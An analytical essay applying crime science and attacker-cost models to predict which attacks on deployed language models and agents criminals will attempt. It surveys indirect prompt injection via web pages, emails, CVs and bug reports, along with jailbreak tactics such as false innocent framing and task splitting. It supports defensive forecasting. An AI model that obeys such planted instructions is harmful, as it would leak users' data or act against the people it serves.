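# Predicting which attacks on deployed language models will actually be attempted

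## What counts as an attack, and how crime science explains crime

Large language models, programs that answer written requests with text, now run inside chatbots, search assistants, customer-service desks and coding tools. Such a product is called a deployed application once it is in real use. Some deployed applications are agents, in which the model can use tools to browse, send email or run code. Security researchers have published many ways to turn these applications against their owners, users or third parties, but people who mean harm have used only some of them.

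Crime science studies why a crime happens at a given place and time. British and American criminologists developed its main ideas in the 1970s and 1980s while working on problems such as burglary and car theft. Its researchers want to know which crimes to expect where, so that people can prevent them. That makes it a reasonable place to look for predictions about attacks on language models.

### Possible, attempted, successful, harmful

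An attack is possible if it would work under some realistic conditions. It becomes an attempt when a person who wants its result tries it for real, so a researcher's demonstration does not count. It succeeds if the application does what the attacker wanted, and it does harm if somebody then loses money, data, time or safety. An attack can succeed without doing harm. For example, in a search it published in April 2026, Google found hidden instructions on public web pages, including a prank that told AI assistants to change their tone of voice.

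Few web pages contain instructions aimed at AI systems, and models rarely follow those instructions in tests. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive and confirmed such instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Adding two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Many of these were not crimes in any ordinary sense, including about 4,000 from people trying to protect their content from AI systems. The researchers then tested whether such instructions work, in 5,200 trials on 13 models. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Google searched the same archive and found mainly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to steer or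 repel AI readers. Only a few instructions were designed to steal data, and the example Google showed was a site author's experiment.

However, both searches started from known phrases (Khodayari and colleagues used 3,963) and then removed false positives, so they would probably miss an instruction worded to look like ordinary prose. Google's archive also leaves out most social media. The counts are therefore good evidence about crude attempts on open web pages but rather weak evidence about skilled ones.

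### Three ways to offend with an application

An offender can misuse a deployed application as a tool against someone else, for example by having a chatbot write affectionate messages to swindle someone they met on a dating site. An offender can also attack the application or its users. For example, a stranger sends an email containing hidden text, and the recipient's AI assistant reads it and forwards private messages to the stranger. Or an offender can steal access, for example by finding the secret key a company uses to access a paid model and selling that access to others.

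*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) adopts a similar scheme from Hayward and Maas, who distinguish crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. In crimes by AI, an AI system acts as an intermediary in something unlawful. Misuse is crime with AI. Stolen access fits less well, because Hayward and Maas's crimes against AI exploit weaknesses in AI systems, while a thief with a stolen key wants the model to work as designed. The forwarded emails fall under both crimes against AI and crimes by AI, since the attacker exploits the assistant and the assistant then forwards the emails. Sorting attacks by what the human offender wants is more useful for predicting attempts. The kinds can also be combined, since a swindler may use a stolen key to run the romance scam.

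Developers train models to decline some requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt meant to get the help anyway. The user may invent an innocent purpose, such as research or fiction, or tell the model that its rules no longer apply. A user can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) measured how much help models gave with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They put fixed sequences of twelve prompts to fourteen models and graded 20,088 results on a six-point scale. About 88.5% were refusals or information too generic to use directly in a fraud, while 5.6% were ready-to-use material or better. Innocent wording drew out more help than openly criminal wording or simple jailbreaks. Models retrained to remove their refusals reached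 the ready-to-use level in 22.5% of cases.

These figures describe text-only help from models available before February 2026, without expert jailbreaking. They also measure only what is possible. No fraudsters took part, and a high score would not have shown that fraudsters were asking models for help.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application, perhaps to make a shop's chatbot ignore the shop's refund rules. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in material the model will read, such as a web page, document or email. Google treats direct injection and jailbreaking as much the same, and in practice they overlap. The distinction between direct and indirect injection matters more because it changes the user's role. A user who jailbreaks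 a chatbot is the offender, but the user of an assistant that reads an attacker's text on a web page is usually the victim and may never see that text.

Indirect injection is possible because many applications, as Khodayari and colleagues explain, combine the developer's instructions and outside material in a single stretch of natural language, with no reliable way to keep the two separate. The attack can do more harm when the application is an agent, since an instruction that would only skew a chatbot's summary can make an agent click, send or delete.

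### Explaining the crime instead of the criminal

Most criminology before the 1970s looked for the causes of crime in the offender's upbringing, character or social position. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, says this confused explaining crime with explaining the criminal. Clarke had worked at the British Home Office, where researchers studied young people in probation hostels and training schools. They found that whether a boy ran away or offended again during his stay seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, describe similar evidence from a 1920s experiment in which researchers gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal coins. Only a few resisted every temptation, and most were dishonest some of the time.

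The best-known theory in this line came from Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson in 1979. American crime had risen sharply through two decades of improving incomes and education, contrary to what theories based on poverty would predict. Cohen and Felson attributed the rise to changes in daily routines. More women went out to work and more people lived alone, so more homes stood empty by day, and those homes held more goods that were both valuable and light. In their routine activity theory, a predatory crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target to meet in the absence of a capable guardian. Felson and Clarke describe the guardian as anyone whose presence puts an offender off, often without meaning to, such as a neighbour, a doorman or a co-worker, and only rarely a police officer. They divide a target's suitability into value, inertia (how hard it is to move), visibility and access,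 all judged from the offender's point of view. They also report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale.

The 1979 evidence was national, so it showed trends moving together but could not show particular burglars finding particular empty houses. According to Simply Psychology's *Routine Activities Theory*, Cohen and two other colleagues tested the idea on individuals in 1981 and found that exposure, closeness to offenders and guardianship accounted for much of the link between social position and the risk of becoming a victim. They used survey data, which makes it hard to tell cause from correlation. Still, the theory implies that crime can rise without offenders becoming more numerous or more wicked, and this matters for new technology. If millions of people give an agent access to their mailboxes, there are more targets, so crime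 could rise even if the offenders stay the same.

Routine activity theory takes the offender as given, while the rational choice perspective explains how offenders decide. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, treat crime as the outcome of the offender's own choices. They borrowed the idea from economics but did not want to assume that offenders calculate perfectly. Their offender seeks money, but also status, sex or excitement, and decides quickly, with limited ability and incomplete information. They separate the slow decision to take up a kind of crime from the quick decision to commit a particular one. They also insist on studying each narrow type of crime separately. A joyrider wants a car with good acceleration, a dealer in parts may prefer an older model, and a lock that stops one may not stop the other. By the same reasoning, "prompt injection" is probably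 too broad a category to predict anything about. A shopkeeper who wants AI search to recommend the shop and a thief who wants passwords may use nearly the same technique, but their potential gains and risks differ.

Clarke used these ideas to develop a programme of opportunity reduction, also called situational crime prevention, which changes the immediate setting so that a specific crime becomes harder to commit, riskier, less rewarding or harder to excuse. The programme rests on the disputed claim that opportunity helps to cause crime. Looking back on the early work, Clarke said that removing opportunities should reduce crime if this claim is true, but that if opportunity only determines when and where a crime takes place, blocked offenders will go elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement.

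### Crimes as scripts

Crime science also describes a crime as a sequence of steps, called a script. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, Cornish borrowed this idea from cognitive science, where the standard example is a restaurant meal: enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay, leave. The steps in a crime script are preparation, entering the setting, waiting for the right conditions, the main act, its aftermath and the exit. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing sets out Cornish's script for car theft with a countermeasure beside each step. Thieves reject cars with alarms, so visible protection works when they are choosing a target. An immobiliser works when they try to start the engine, and a barrier works when they try to leave the car park.

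The method exposes gaps in what investigators know, because it requires an entry for every stage, even those nobody has asked offenders about. It also covers failed and abandoned crimes, since a script can break down at any step. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, support the approach but find the borrowed concept of a script unclear and too narrow for the research that now depends on it.

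An indirect prompt injection can be written as a script with roughly these steps: the attacker writes the text and places it where a model may read it, an application retrieves it, the model complies, the application has the permissions to carry out the instruction, and the attacker gains something worth having. The 8% that Khodayari and colleagues measured is the rate of compliance alone, in a test where the model had only to summarise a page, and an attacker must also get through all the other steps.

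### What changes online

Much of this carries over readily to romance scams. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) describe the script in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*. The fraudster opens a fake account on a dating service, picks a victim, spends time winning trust and then asks for money. The target is visible because dating profiles are meant for strangers to read. A moderator, a sceptical friend or an alert bank clerk can serve as guardian. The six stages that Mai and colleagues used for their prompts (planning, reconnaissance, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling) are much the same as the steps in this script. A language model could save the fraudster work at some of these stages by drafting the false identity and keeping up the conversation, but it is less obvious how it would help to collect the money.

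Place is harder to translate, because routine activity theory needs offender and target to converge, and some criminologists have argued that every point online is at zero distance from every other. Ife and colleagues think this goes too far, because some sites take many more links to reach than others and people online still keep to familiar sites. Offender and target also need not be active at the same time. A booby-trapped advertisement can lie dormant until somebody opens the page, and an attacker using indirect injection may have planted the text months before an agent reads it. If offender and target converge anywhere, it is in the model's input, where the attacker's words appear beside the user's. Ife and colleagues propose to define a "cyberplace" by its location, state and function together. By that definition, a mailbox that only its owner reads would become a different place once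 an agent could read it and send replies.

Guardianship fits worst. Ife and colleagues count software such as spam filters, firewalls and antivirus programs as guardians. But when Leukfeldt and Yar tested the theory in 2016 on a survey of 9,161 people and six types of cybercrime, technical guardianship and the target's value had almost no measurable effect on who became a victim. Visibility mattered consistently, and people's own caution mattered for only some crimes, as Simply Psychology reports. One plausible reading is that much online crime goes out to everyone at once, so a spammer doesn't see a target's filter the way a burglar sees a neighbour at the window. Such software may stop an attempt from succeeding without discouraging it, and a prediction of attempts has to treat those as different effects.

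A language model can play several roles in a crime. It is a guardian when it refuses to help a fraudster. When it does help, it is what Clarke calls a crime facilitator, like a getaway car or a gun. It is the target when someone uses a stolen key to access it.

### Should we expect every attack that works?

Security work often starts from a different assumption. Google argues in its post that because public research has shown indirect prompt injection to be possible, "we should expect real-world adversaries to exploit these vulnerabilities to cause harm."

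This is sound for someone designing an application. The designer has to choose safeguards before release, without knowing who will attack. An unnecessary check is slightly inconvenient, while an open route into users' mailboxes may do great harm. Attackers also adapt, and moving an online operation takes almost no money or effort compared with moving a physical one, so a defence that relies on nobody attempting an attack can fail without warning.

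The assumption is a poor forecast because it makes the same prediction for every attack that works. It gives no basis for predicting which of two feasible attacks will come first, or whether to expect ten attempts or ten million. Taken literally, it would have predicted far more data theft than Google found. Researchers had published working methods for stealing data in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them on the pages it searched. Google explains this much as Cornish and Clarke might, by saying that attackers weigh costs against benefits and that these attacks had looked exotic, difficult and unreliable. It expects that to change as AI systems become more valuable targets and attackers use agents to cut their costs. Detections in its malicious category had already risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, from a small base.

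Critics of routine activity theory complain that research using it mostly describes crimes after the event and seldom forecasts them. Once an attack has happened, a researcher can always say that the target was suitable and the guardian absent. To predict attacks on language models, a researcher would have to define value, effort and guardianship before anyone counts the attempts.

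## When an attack is worth attempting: a model of the attacker's choice

A person who attacks applications for money has other uses for their time. An attack makes sense for them only if it should earn more than the best of those other uses. As a formula, they attempt it if

N(pG − c − qS) − F > V

N is the number of targets the attack reaches, and p is the chance of success against each one. G is the attacker's payoff from each success. For each target, the attacker spends c, perhaps on a model's time, and faces a chance q of a punishment, which would mean a loss of S. F is the fixed cost, which is everything the attacker spends before reaching the first target, such as weeks of work on a method or the price of a ready-made tool. V is the value of the attacker's best alternative, which may be another attack, a legal job or a free evening.

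Success here means completing the whole crime script, so p is usually lower than the model's rate of compliance. If 1% of agents comply with a planted instruction, and one compliance in ten yields something the attacker can sell, p is 0.1%. G is what the attacker keeps after paying whoever turns the loot into cash, which can be much less than the victim loses. The term qS is an approximation, since courts don't punish a person separately for each of 100,000 targets. The approximation holds while the total chance of arrest stays small.

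V matters because a profitable attack is still not worth attempting if an older one is more profitable. All of these quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so a filter that halves the true value of p discourages only attackers who know about it or have noticed their results getting worse.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction on web pages that tells any agent reading it to send the user's personal data to the attacker's server. The figures in this example are invented. The pages get 100,000 visits from agents (N), each successful theft is worth $50 (G), preparation costs $5,000 (F), and the attacker could make $2,000 doing something else (V). The cost per visit and the chance of punishment are zero.

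If the instruction works on 0.01% of visits, the attacker gets ten sets of data worth $500 and is $4,500 out of pocket. Nobody who foresaw this would try it. At 2%, the same pages bring in $100,000. The attack breaks even when the income NpG equals F + V, which is $7,000, so p has to be 0.14%. In general, the attack is worth attempting if

p > (F + V)/(NG) + (c + qS)/G

The first fraction shrinks as the attack reaches more targets, because the attacker can spread the fixed cost over all of them. The second fraction doesn't shrink, because its cost recurs with every target and stays the same size relative to the gain.

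| Change to the example (all else equal) | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.14% |
| Ten times as many agent visits | 0.014% |
| Fixed cost of $500 instead of $5,000 | 0.05% |
| One-in-a-million chance per visit of a punishment costing $50,000 | 0.24% |
| Cost of 10 cents per visit | 0.34% |
| Alternative worth $20,000 instead of $2,000 | 0.5% |
| Data worth $5 instead of $50 | 1.4% |

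An attacker who pays 10 cents a visit needs a success rate above 0.2%, however many agents visit. Outsiders don't know a real attacker's G or V precisely, so the rule is poor at forecasting the number of attempts. It is more useful for comparisons, such as which of two attacks is likely to come first, or whether attempts are likely to rise or fall when a cost changes.

### Attacks that work once and lose money at scale

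The idea that an attack can work and still be unprofitable is older than language models. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) wanted to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, although many of them do insecure things. When someone attacks millions of people at once, their income depends on the defences of the whole crowd, which Florêncio and Herley call a sum-of-effort defence. Security analysts often reason instead about the weakest link, where an attacker studies one person and gets in through that person's poorest defence, but a mass attacker can't study each target this way.

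Their example is your dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account. But finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. To use invented numbers, suppose each name costs $2 in labor to find and gives access to one account in 10,000, worth $1,000. The attacker then spends $2 for an expected return of 10 cents. Since pG − c is negative, the loss grows with N.

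Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that an attack is worth attempting only if its average gain exceeds its average cost, including the cost of failed attempts, finding victims and collecting the money. Herley rejects the common view that online attacks cost practically nothing, because if that were true there would be far more spam. Attackers are also too few to focus on every user individually. Even if there were two million attackers, there would be a thousand users for each one, so most users can't have an attacker determined to target them personally.

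Some attacks avoid much of this problem because reaching twice as many people adds little to the cost. One example is phishing, in which the attacker sends messages that imitate a bank or another trusted sender. Herley thinks that only a minority of attack types are scalable in this way, and that the rest need work on each victim. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that attackers who do this work must make up for reaching fewer people by choosing victims of above-average value. They can do this only if the value is concentrated in a few people and visible from outside.

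Finding profitable victims is hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be one, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, even after decades of development, a mammogram is only about 14.5 times as likely to be positive in a woman with breast cancer as in a woman without it.

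A successful break-in may also earn the attacker little. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with stolen passwords needs "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send on an irreversible one. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers. According to Herley, passwords are plentiful, and the supply of mules limits this kind of theft. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

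### The work-averse attacker

A criminal who already has a working method has less reason to get a new one. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) turns this idea into a model and tests it on attacks against ordinary software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it.

In their model, developing an exploit has a large fixed cost and continuing to use it costs almost nothing. Income from the exploit declines as the owners of vulnerable computers install the patch, and the attacker pays for a new exploit only when the old one no longer earns enough. In the notation above, the new exploit costs F and the old one supplies V. The waiting time comes out as

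T* = (1/δ) × log[C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ)]

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, M is the number of machines that only the new exploit would open, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ measures how heavily the attacker discounts future income. The wait is longer when C is higher and shorter when M is larger. If C falls to nearly nothing, the attacker has no reason to wait and becomes the all-powerful opponent of traditional security models, who may use any flaw at any time.

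Allodi and colleagues drew three main predictions from this: mass attackers would mostly use one exploit per version of a program, would prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and would be slow to take up new ones. They tested these predictions on about two million attack records from the antivirus company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. Each record paired an earlier attack with a later one, so they could see whether both used the same flaw.

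For every kind of software, attacks on two different flaws in the same version were generally the rarest combination, as expected if attackers avoid work, though on servers the difference was small enough to be chance. The researchers traced an apparent exception, Internet Explorer, to a single pair of flaws. The second exploit was essentially the first with the code rearranged and the variables renamed, so it took almost no work to write, and a work-averse attacker would readily use it. Attackers were also slow to change exploits. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same ones. The evidence that attackers prefer flaws that are easy to exploit is less direct, because it comes from a regression that explains only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

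Another possible explanation, besides work aversion, is that only a handful of people can write good exploits and those people are busy. Allodi and colleagues doubt this, since several sellers compete in the criminal markets, but they couldn't watch the developers at work. Their results apply only to mass attackers, not to groups that prepare an attack on one valuable victim.

*The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* (Allodi, 2015) had already used Symantec's data to measure how unevenly attackers target vulnerabilities. Between July 2009 and December 2012, Symantec's products recorded 75.7 million attacks on 374 vulnerabilities. The data exclude vulnerabilities that nobody exploited. In most kinds of software, fewer than 10% of the exploited vulnerabilities drew more than 90% of the attacks, but in plug-ins such as Flash Player the top 10% drew only 31%. Allodi suggests that users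 seldom update software that runs in the background, which would keep old flaws useful to attackers. Allodi also plotted attacks over time for QuickTime and Internet Explorer, and found that a new exploit tended to rise when an old one declined.

These two papers share a data source, so they don't count as independent evidence. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) provides better evidence on the role of cost. Allodi got into a Russian crime forum and compared the exploits on sale there with those that Symantec saw in mass use. The odds of mass use halved with each doubling of an exploit's price and doubled with each doubling of the number of replies to its advertisement. Exploits sold on their own cost almost $3,000 on average, and half of them appeared within 75 days of the flaw's publication. Criminals could rent a kit of older exploits for about $700 for three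 weeks, and half of the exploits in kits were more than 294 days old when they first appeared. The study covered one market with 38 packages on offer, and replies may have gone to the exploits that worked best. Still, the results are consistent with most criminals buying old, cheap exploits that work well enough.

### What language models do to the costs

All of that evidence comes from before criminals had capable language models. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that such models will change the economics of attacks. Attackers have had to choose between using one crude method on millions of victims and putting a lot of work into a single victim. With ransomware, for instance, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for their return. They use it on everyone because nearly everyone wants their files back, even though a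 particular victim might pay more to keep a secret. Criminals could use a model to read each victim's files and tailor the threat to what it finds.

The researchers tested this on half a million emails from Enron, the failed energy company. From one employee's messages, a model inferred that he was having an affair with a colleague. Processing the whole collection that way would have cost several thousand dollars. A simpler search for passwords cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for a conventional tool. The model found about twice as many passwords with fewer false alarms, so the extra expense would be justified if a password was worth more than about 40 cents.

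Carlini and colleagues also gave a model the code of 200 little-used browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported 54 as vulnerable, of which 19 really were, and three of the flaws were serious. Running the model cost $270, and they judged that such an attack would probably not pay at that price. But that is $90 per serious flaw, or 9 cents per user for an extension with a thousand users. Their judgement therefore seems to depend more on how little an attacker could collect from so few people, and on the human work of checking 54 reports, than on the cost of the model.

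Costs have fallen since. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites two estimates of how fast the price of a given level of model performance falls each year. One is a factor of 10 to 1,000, and the other is about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another. If the cost of the extension scan fell tenfold each year, it would be about $7 by the end of 2026.

Many attacks now cost almost nothing per target. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a phishing email tailored to its recipient at $0.002 to $0.004, or $2,000 to $4,000 for a million emails. This undermines the argument about the dog's name, at least where the name is on social media. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that runs a ransomware attack from start to finish for about $0.70, and predicts that small victims who were once unprofitable will become worth attacking. *Adversarial Bug Reports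 as a Security Risk* (2025) tested attacks on a model that reads bug reports and repairs code. A malicious report cost about $0.0003 to generate, and 90% of the reports led the model to write the kind of patch the attacker wanted.

The fixed cost of finding new flaws has fallen too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a thousand runs of an Anthropic model on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, cost less than $50. F should still include the cost of all the runs, because nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed. Skill matters less as well. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

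Attackers can also work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it repairs, then exploit that flaw on systems that haven't installed the patch. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that the same model had built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reports that the model also built exploits for 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws, each for under $2,000 and the fastest in 31 minutes. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of them. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* reports an estimate by Anthropic's researchers that one person without special expertise could turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars.

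This weakens the work-averse model, which depends on new exploits being expensive. However, $2,000 is not far below the $3,000 that a stand-alone exploit cost on Allodi's forum. The bigger change is in time, from months to hours.

The other terms have changed less. Anthropic notes that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and money. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) distinguishes a suspected flaw from a reliable exploit. Brokers have paid millions of dollars for reliable phone and browser exploits, and that price needn't fall to the cost of running a model. None of these figures is evidence that recruiting money mules or selling stolen data has become easier. Language models also make the old attacks cheaper, which raises V. A criminal whose ordinary phishing has become more profitable has less reason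 to learn how to attack AI agents.

### Five predictions

Applied to deployed applications, the rule and this evidence lead to five predictions.

1. Most attempts will reuse a few cheap methods. An attacker whose method works has little reason to pay F again, and others can copy the method for less than it cost to invent. An even spread of attempts across the published methods would refute this, and so would a concentration on expensive ones. Allodi's plug-ins, where the top tenth of flaws drew less than a third of the attacks, give an idea of what failure would look like. A search for known phrases is a weak test of the prediction.

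2. Attackers will take up advanced published attacks late or never. "Advanced" here means that the attack needs specialist skill or long adjustment to each application. Such an attack has to beat a simpler one that still works, and it starts with a higher F. The prediction fails if criminals regularly adopt advanced attacks within a few weeks of publication while the simple ones are still succeeding. It is the most fragile of the five, since a model that can turn a research paper into working code removes much of the fixed cost. So does a seller who packages the attack as a tool, and researchers would need to record when that happens.

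3. Attempts will cluster where a way to benefit already exists. A criminal who can already sell stolen accounts needs only a new way of stealing them, while one who obtains something without a buyer has to build a market first. The malicious bug reports make a good test. They are extremely cheap and usually work, but it isn't obvious how most people would make money from an insecure patch in someone else's program. If attackers send them in large numbers before anyone has found a way to profit, and generally attempt whatever is feasible regardless of whether it pays, the prediction is wrong.

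4. Attempts will rise as agents gain access to more of value, or as attacks get cheaper. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) has a clear example. An attacker posts a false report that automated trading agents will read, such as the arrest of a chief executive, and trades ahead of their reaction. Writing the report costs less than a cent, and the estimated profit is about $10 for each agent on the feed. With ten agents this is pocket money, and with 10,000 it is $100,000 for the same effort, although trading leaves records with a broker and the risk of punishment may be considerable. The growth need not be smooth, because attempts can stay near zero until the gain crosses the threshold. If agents' access to money and accounts grew several-fold over a few years, defences stayed about the same and attempts did not increase, the prediction would be wrong. A rise in detections alone wouldn't confirm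 it, as the detectors may have improved.

5. Blocking one route will move some attempts but not all of them. A blocked attacker turns to their next-best option, which for some is another attack and for others is giving up. Those with tools and skills that fit another route should be the likeliest to move. Allodi's exploits that rose as others declined look like movement of this kind, though the plots cover only two programs and can't show whether the same people were responsible. Two results would refute the prediction: total attempts across all routes staying the same after a block, or no increase anywhere else.

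### Where the rule fails

The rule works best for attackers who want money, but Carlini and colleagues list some who wanted something else. Curiosity led to the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet, and in 1996 hackers changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". The pranks that Google found hidden in web pages also had motives other than money.

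We can stretch the rule to cover such people by counting fun, status or a political message as part of G, much as Allodi and colleagues allow revenue to include "kudos" on hacker forums. But if G is whatever the attacker turned out to want, no attempt could contradict the rule. For a hobbyist, difficulty may even be part of the reward. The second prediction would then be backwards, with people trying an attack because it is advanced.

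A state intelligence service may want one particular official's mailbox, so N is 1 and the service will accept almost any cost. It may still choose the cheapest route that works, but a high F won't protect the official for long. The service also has less to gain from cheaper tools. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues expected models to make little difference to states that already had all the resources they needed.

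Poor information affects ordinary criminals too. Herley complains that the press makes cybercrime look like an easy way to make billions, and Allodi expects would-be criminals to get cheated in most underground markets. Newcomers may therefore keep attempting attacks that lose money, as long as they keep hearing such stories. The opposite mistake, leaving a profitable attack unused, is harder to observe. It may happen because nobody has found out which victims would pay, and an attacker can learn that only by attacking many people who won't.

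## Who attacks language models and what they gain

Whether an attack is worth attempting can depend on who the attacker is. A bored student and a restaurant owner may both try to make a chatbot recommend a particular restaurant, but only the owner has a reason to keep trying for a month. The numbers in the attacker's rule therefore differ between them, and some of the gains aren't financial.

### The main groups

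Roughly, the groups differ like this:

| Group | What they gain | Budget and skill | What they fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranksters and the curious | Amusement, status among peers | Spare time; anything from no skill to expert | A banned account |
| Marketers and job applicants | Customers or an interview, so money indirectly | Small budget, little skill | A lost search ranking or a rejection |
| Site owners resisting scrapers | Control over their own content | A line of text | Almost nothing |
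| Fraudsters | Money | Small budget; better at persuading than programming | Closed accounts, arrest |
| Resellers of model access | Money | Small budget, some technical skill | Closed accounts, and arrest if they stole the access |
| Organised intruders | Money, from extortion or stolen data | Large budget, specialists | Arrest, infiltration by police |
| State groups | Intelligence, political influence, sometimes money | Very large budget, experts | Exposure of the operation |

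A job applicant can add a line of white text to a CV telling the employer's screening model to rate the candidate highly. This takes a minute, and the likely penalty is a rejection that most applicants expect anyway. A tiny chance of success is therefore enough to justify trying, so such attempts could be common even if they rarely work.

Some marketers try to influence what chatbots say. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports that users of cybercrime forums traded advice on getting chatbots to mention their brands, for example by building up a presence on Reddit. One user claimed to own over 30% of the sources a chatbot relied on for some topic, but said this hadn't brought in any visitors yet.

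Site owners hardly count as attackers, although they use the same technique. A blogger who hides a line telling AI programs not to copy the page wants control over their own writing. Some attackers want power over another person. In 2023 a forum user offered to make fake nude pictures of any woman for $1 each. The seller wanted money, and the buyers presumably wanted to humiliate someone.

Resellers make money by selling access to the best models for less than the official price. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, quote a seller who charged $80 for a Google account with an AI subscription that normally costs $250 a month. Some buyers of unofficial access aren't otherwise criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the demand to high prices and regional restrictions, both of which also affect researchers and students.

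Professional criminals have more to fear from using AI than pranksters do. The forum users that Dupont and colleagues studied generally believed that OpenAI and Anthropic were helping the police, and one advised others to imagine they were sitting in an investigator's office whenever they opened a chat. They also suspected that some criminal AI services were police traps or had a back door for taking whatever the customer had stolen. State groups have less reason to worry about arrest, since they work for the government that would have to hand them over.

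### How the forum study worked

The study by Hughes and colleagues provides the fullest evidence on what ordinary offenders do with AI. They searched a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They kept the 97,895 matching threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Because the search words were so broad, some of these threads are on unrelated subjects, such as welcoming new members, so the total isn't a count of threads about AI.

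The researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that a statistical model had identified. A language model on their own machines picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern coding with AI. About a fifth of its picks were irrelevant, and it almost always got the finer categories wrong. The researchers also found that its selection misrepresented the whole, because it favoured long discussions of programming and missed much more common uses. The random samples corrected for this, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. The study is therefore better evidence of which kinds of use existed than of how common each one was.

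### Small money and crowded markets

Forum users mainly used AI for low-level fraud and passive-income schemes, and much less for hacking. They filled blogs with generated articles to earn advertising money, sold generated e-books, ran fake social media accounts and kept up conversations in romance scams. A typical scheme earned a few hundred dollars a week at best and still involved a lot of copying, pasting and editing by hand.

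People had already automated these businesses, which earned little from each page or message. A language model suited them because they needed large amounts of text, and because platforms find it harder to recognise varied text as the work of a bot. This fits the prediction that attempts will cluster where people already have a way to benefit.

AI didn't make these users rich. From 2024, people running blogs complained that their income was falling, and blamed Google's AI summaries and readers who asked a chatbot instead of searching. Many responded by publishing even more. Some romance scammers thought chatbots were taking their victims, since lonely people could now get affection from a machine, and that the remaining victims had become suspicious. A few scammers moved to slower, more personal conversations and charged more. In terms of the attacker's rule, AI lowered the cost per target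 for everybody, and competition then reduced the gain.

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) found in *All the Pieces Matter!* that AI was discussed less in fraud communities that deal more directly with money. They searched about 373,000 posts and comments in nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum, for 32 expressions such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake". Only 0.30% contained one, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The bank fraud community had three such posts or comments, the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the money laundering community had five, the first after 27 months.

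These two communities are small, but they would have had about 9 and 16 at the average rate of the other communities, excluding hacking. Sundriyal and colleagues can't tell whether AI is slow to arrive there, has little to offer, or is something these offenders don't mention in public. Herley's argument about money mules makes it plausible that AI has little to offer, because a better-written message doesn't supply anyone willing to receive stolen money.

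### Criminal chatbots

Sellers on these forums also advertised "Dark AI", chatbots that would supposedly help with any crime. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied the first wave, from 2023, and found 14 services for sale and 198 free projects on two public websites that host chatbots. The most expensive service cost $199 a month, while one established computer worm sold for $399. Most of these products added little to existing models. At least four of the 14 services ran on OpenAI's models, and others used a freely available model without safeguards.

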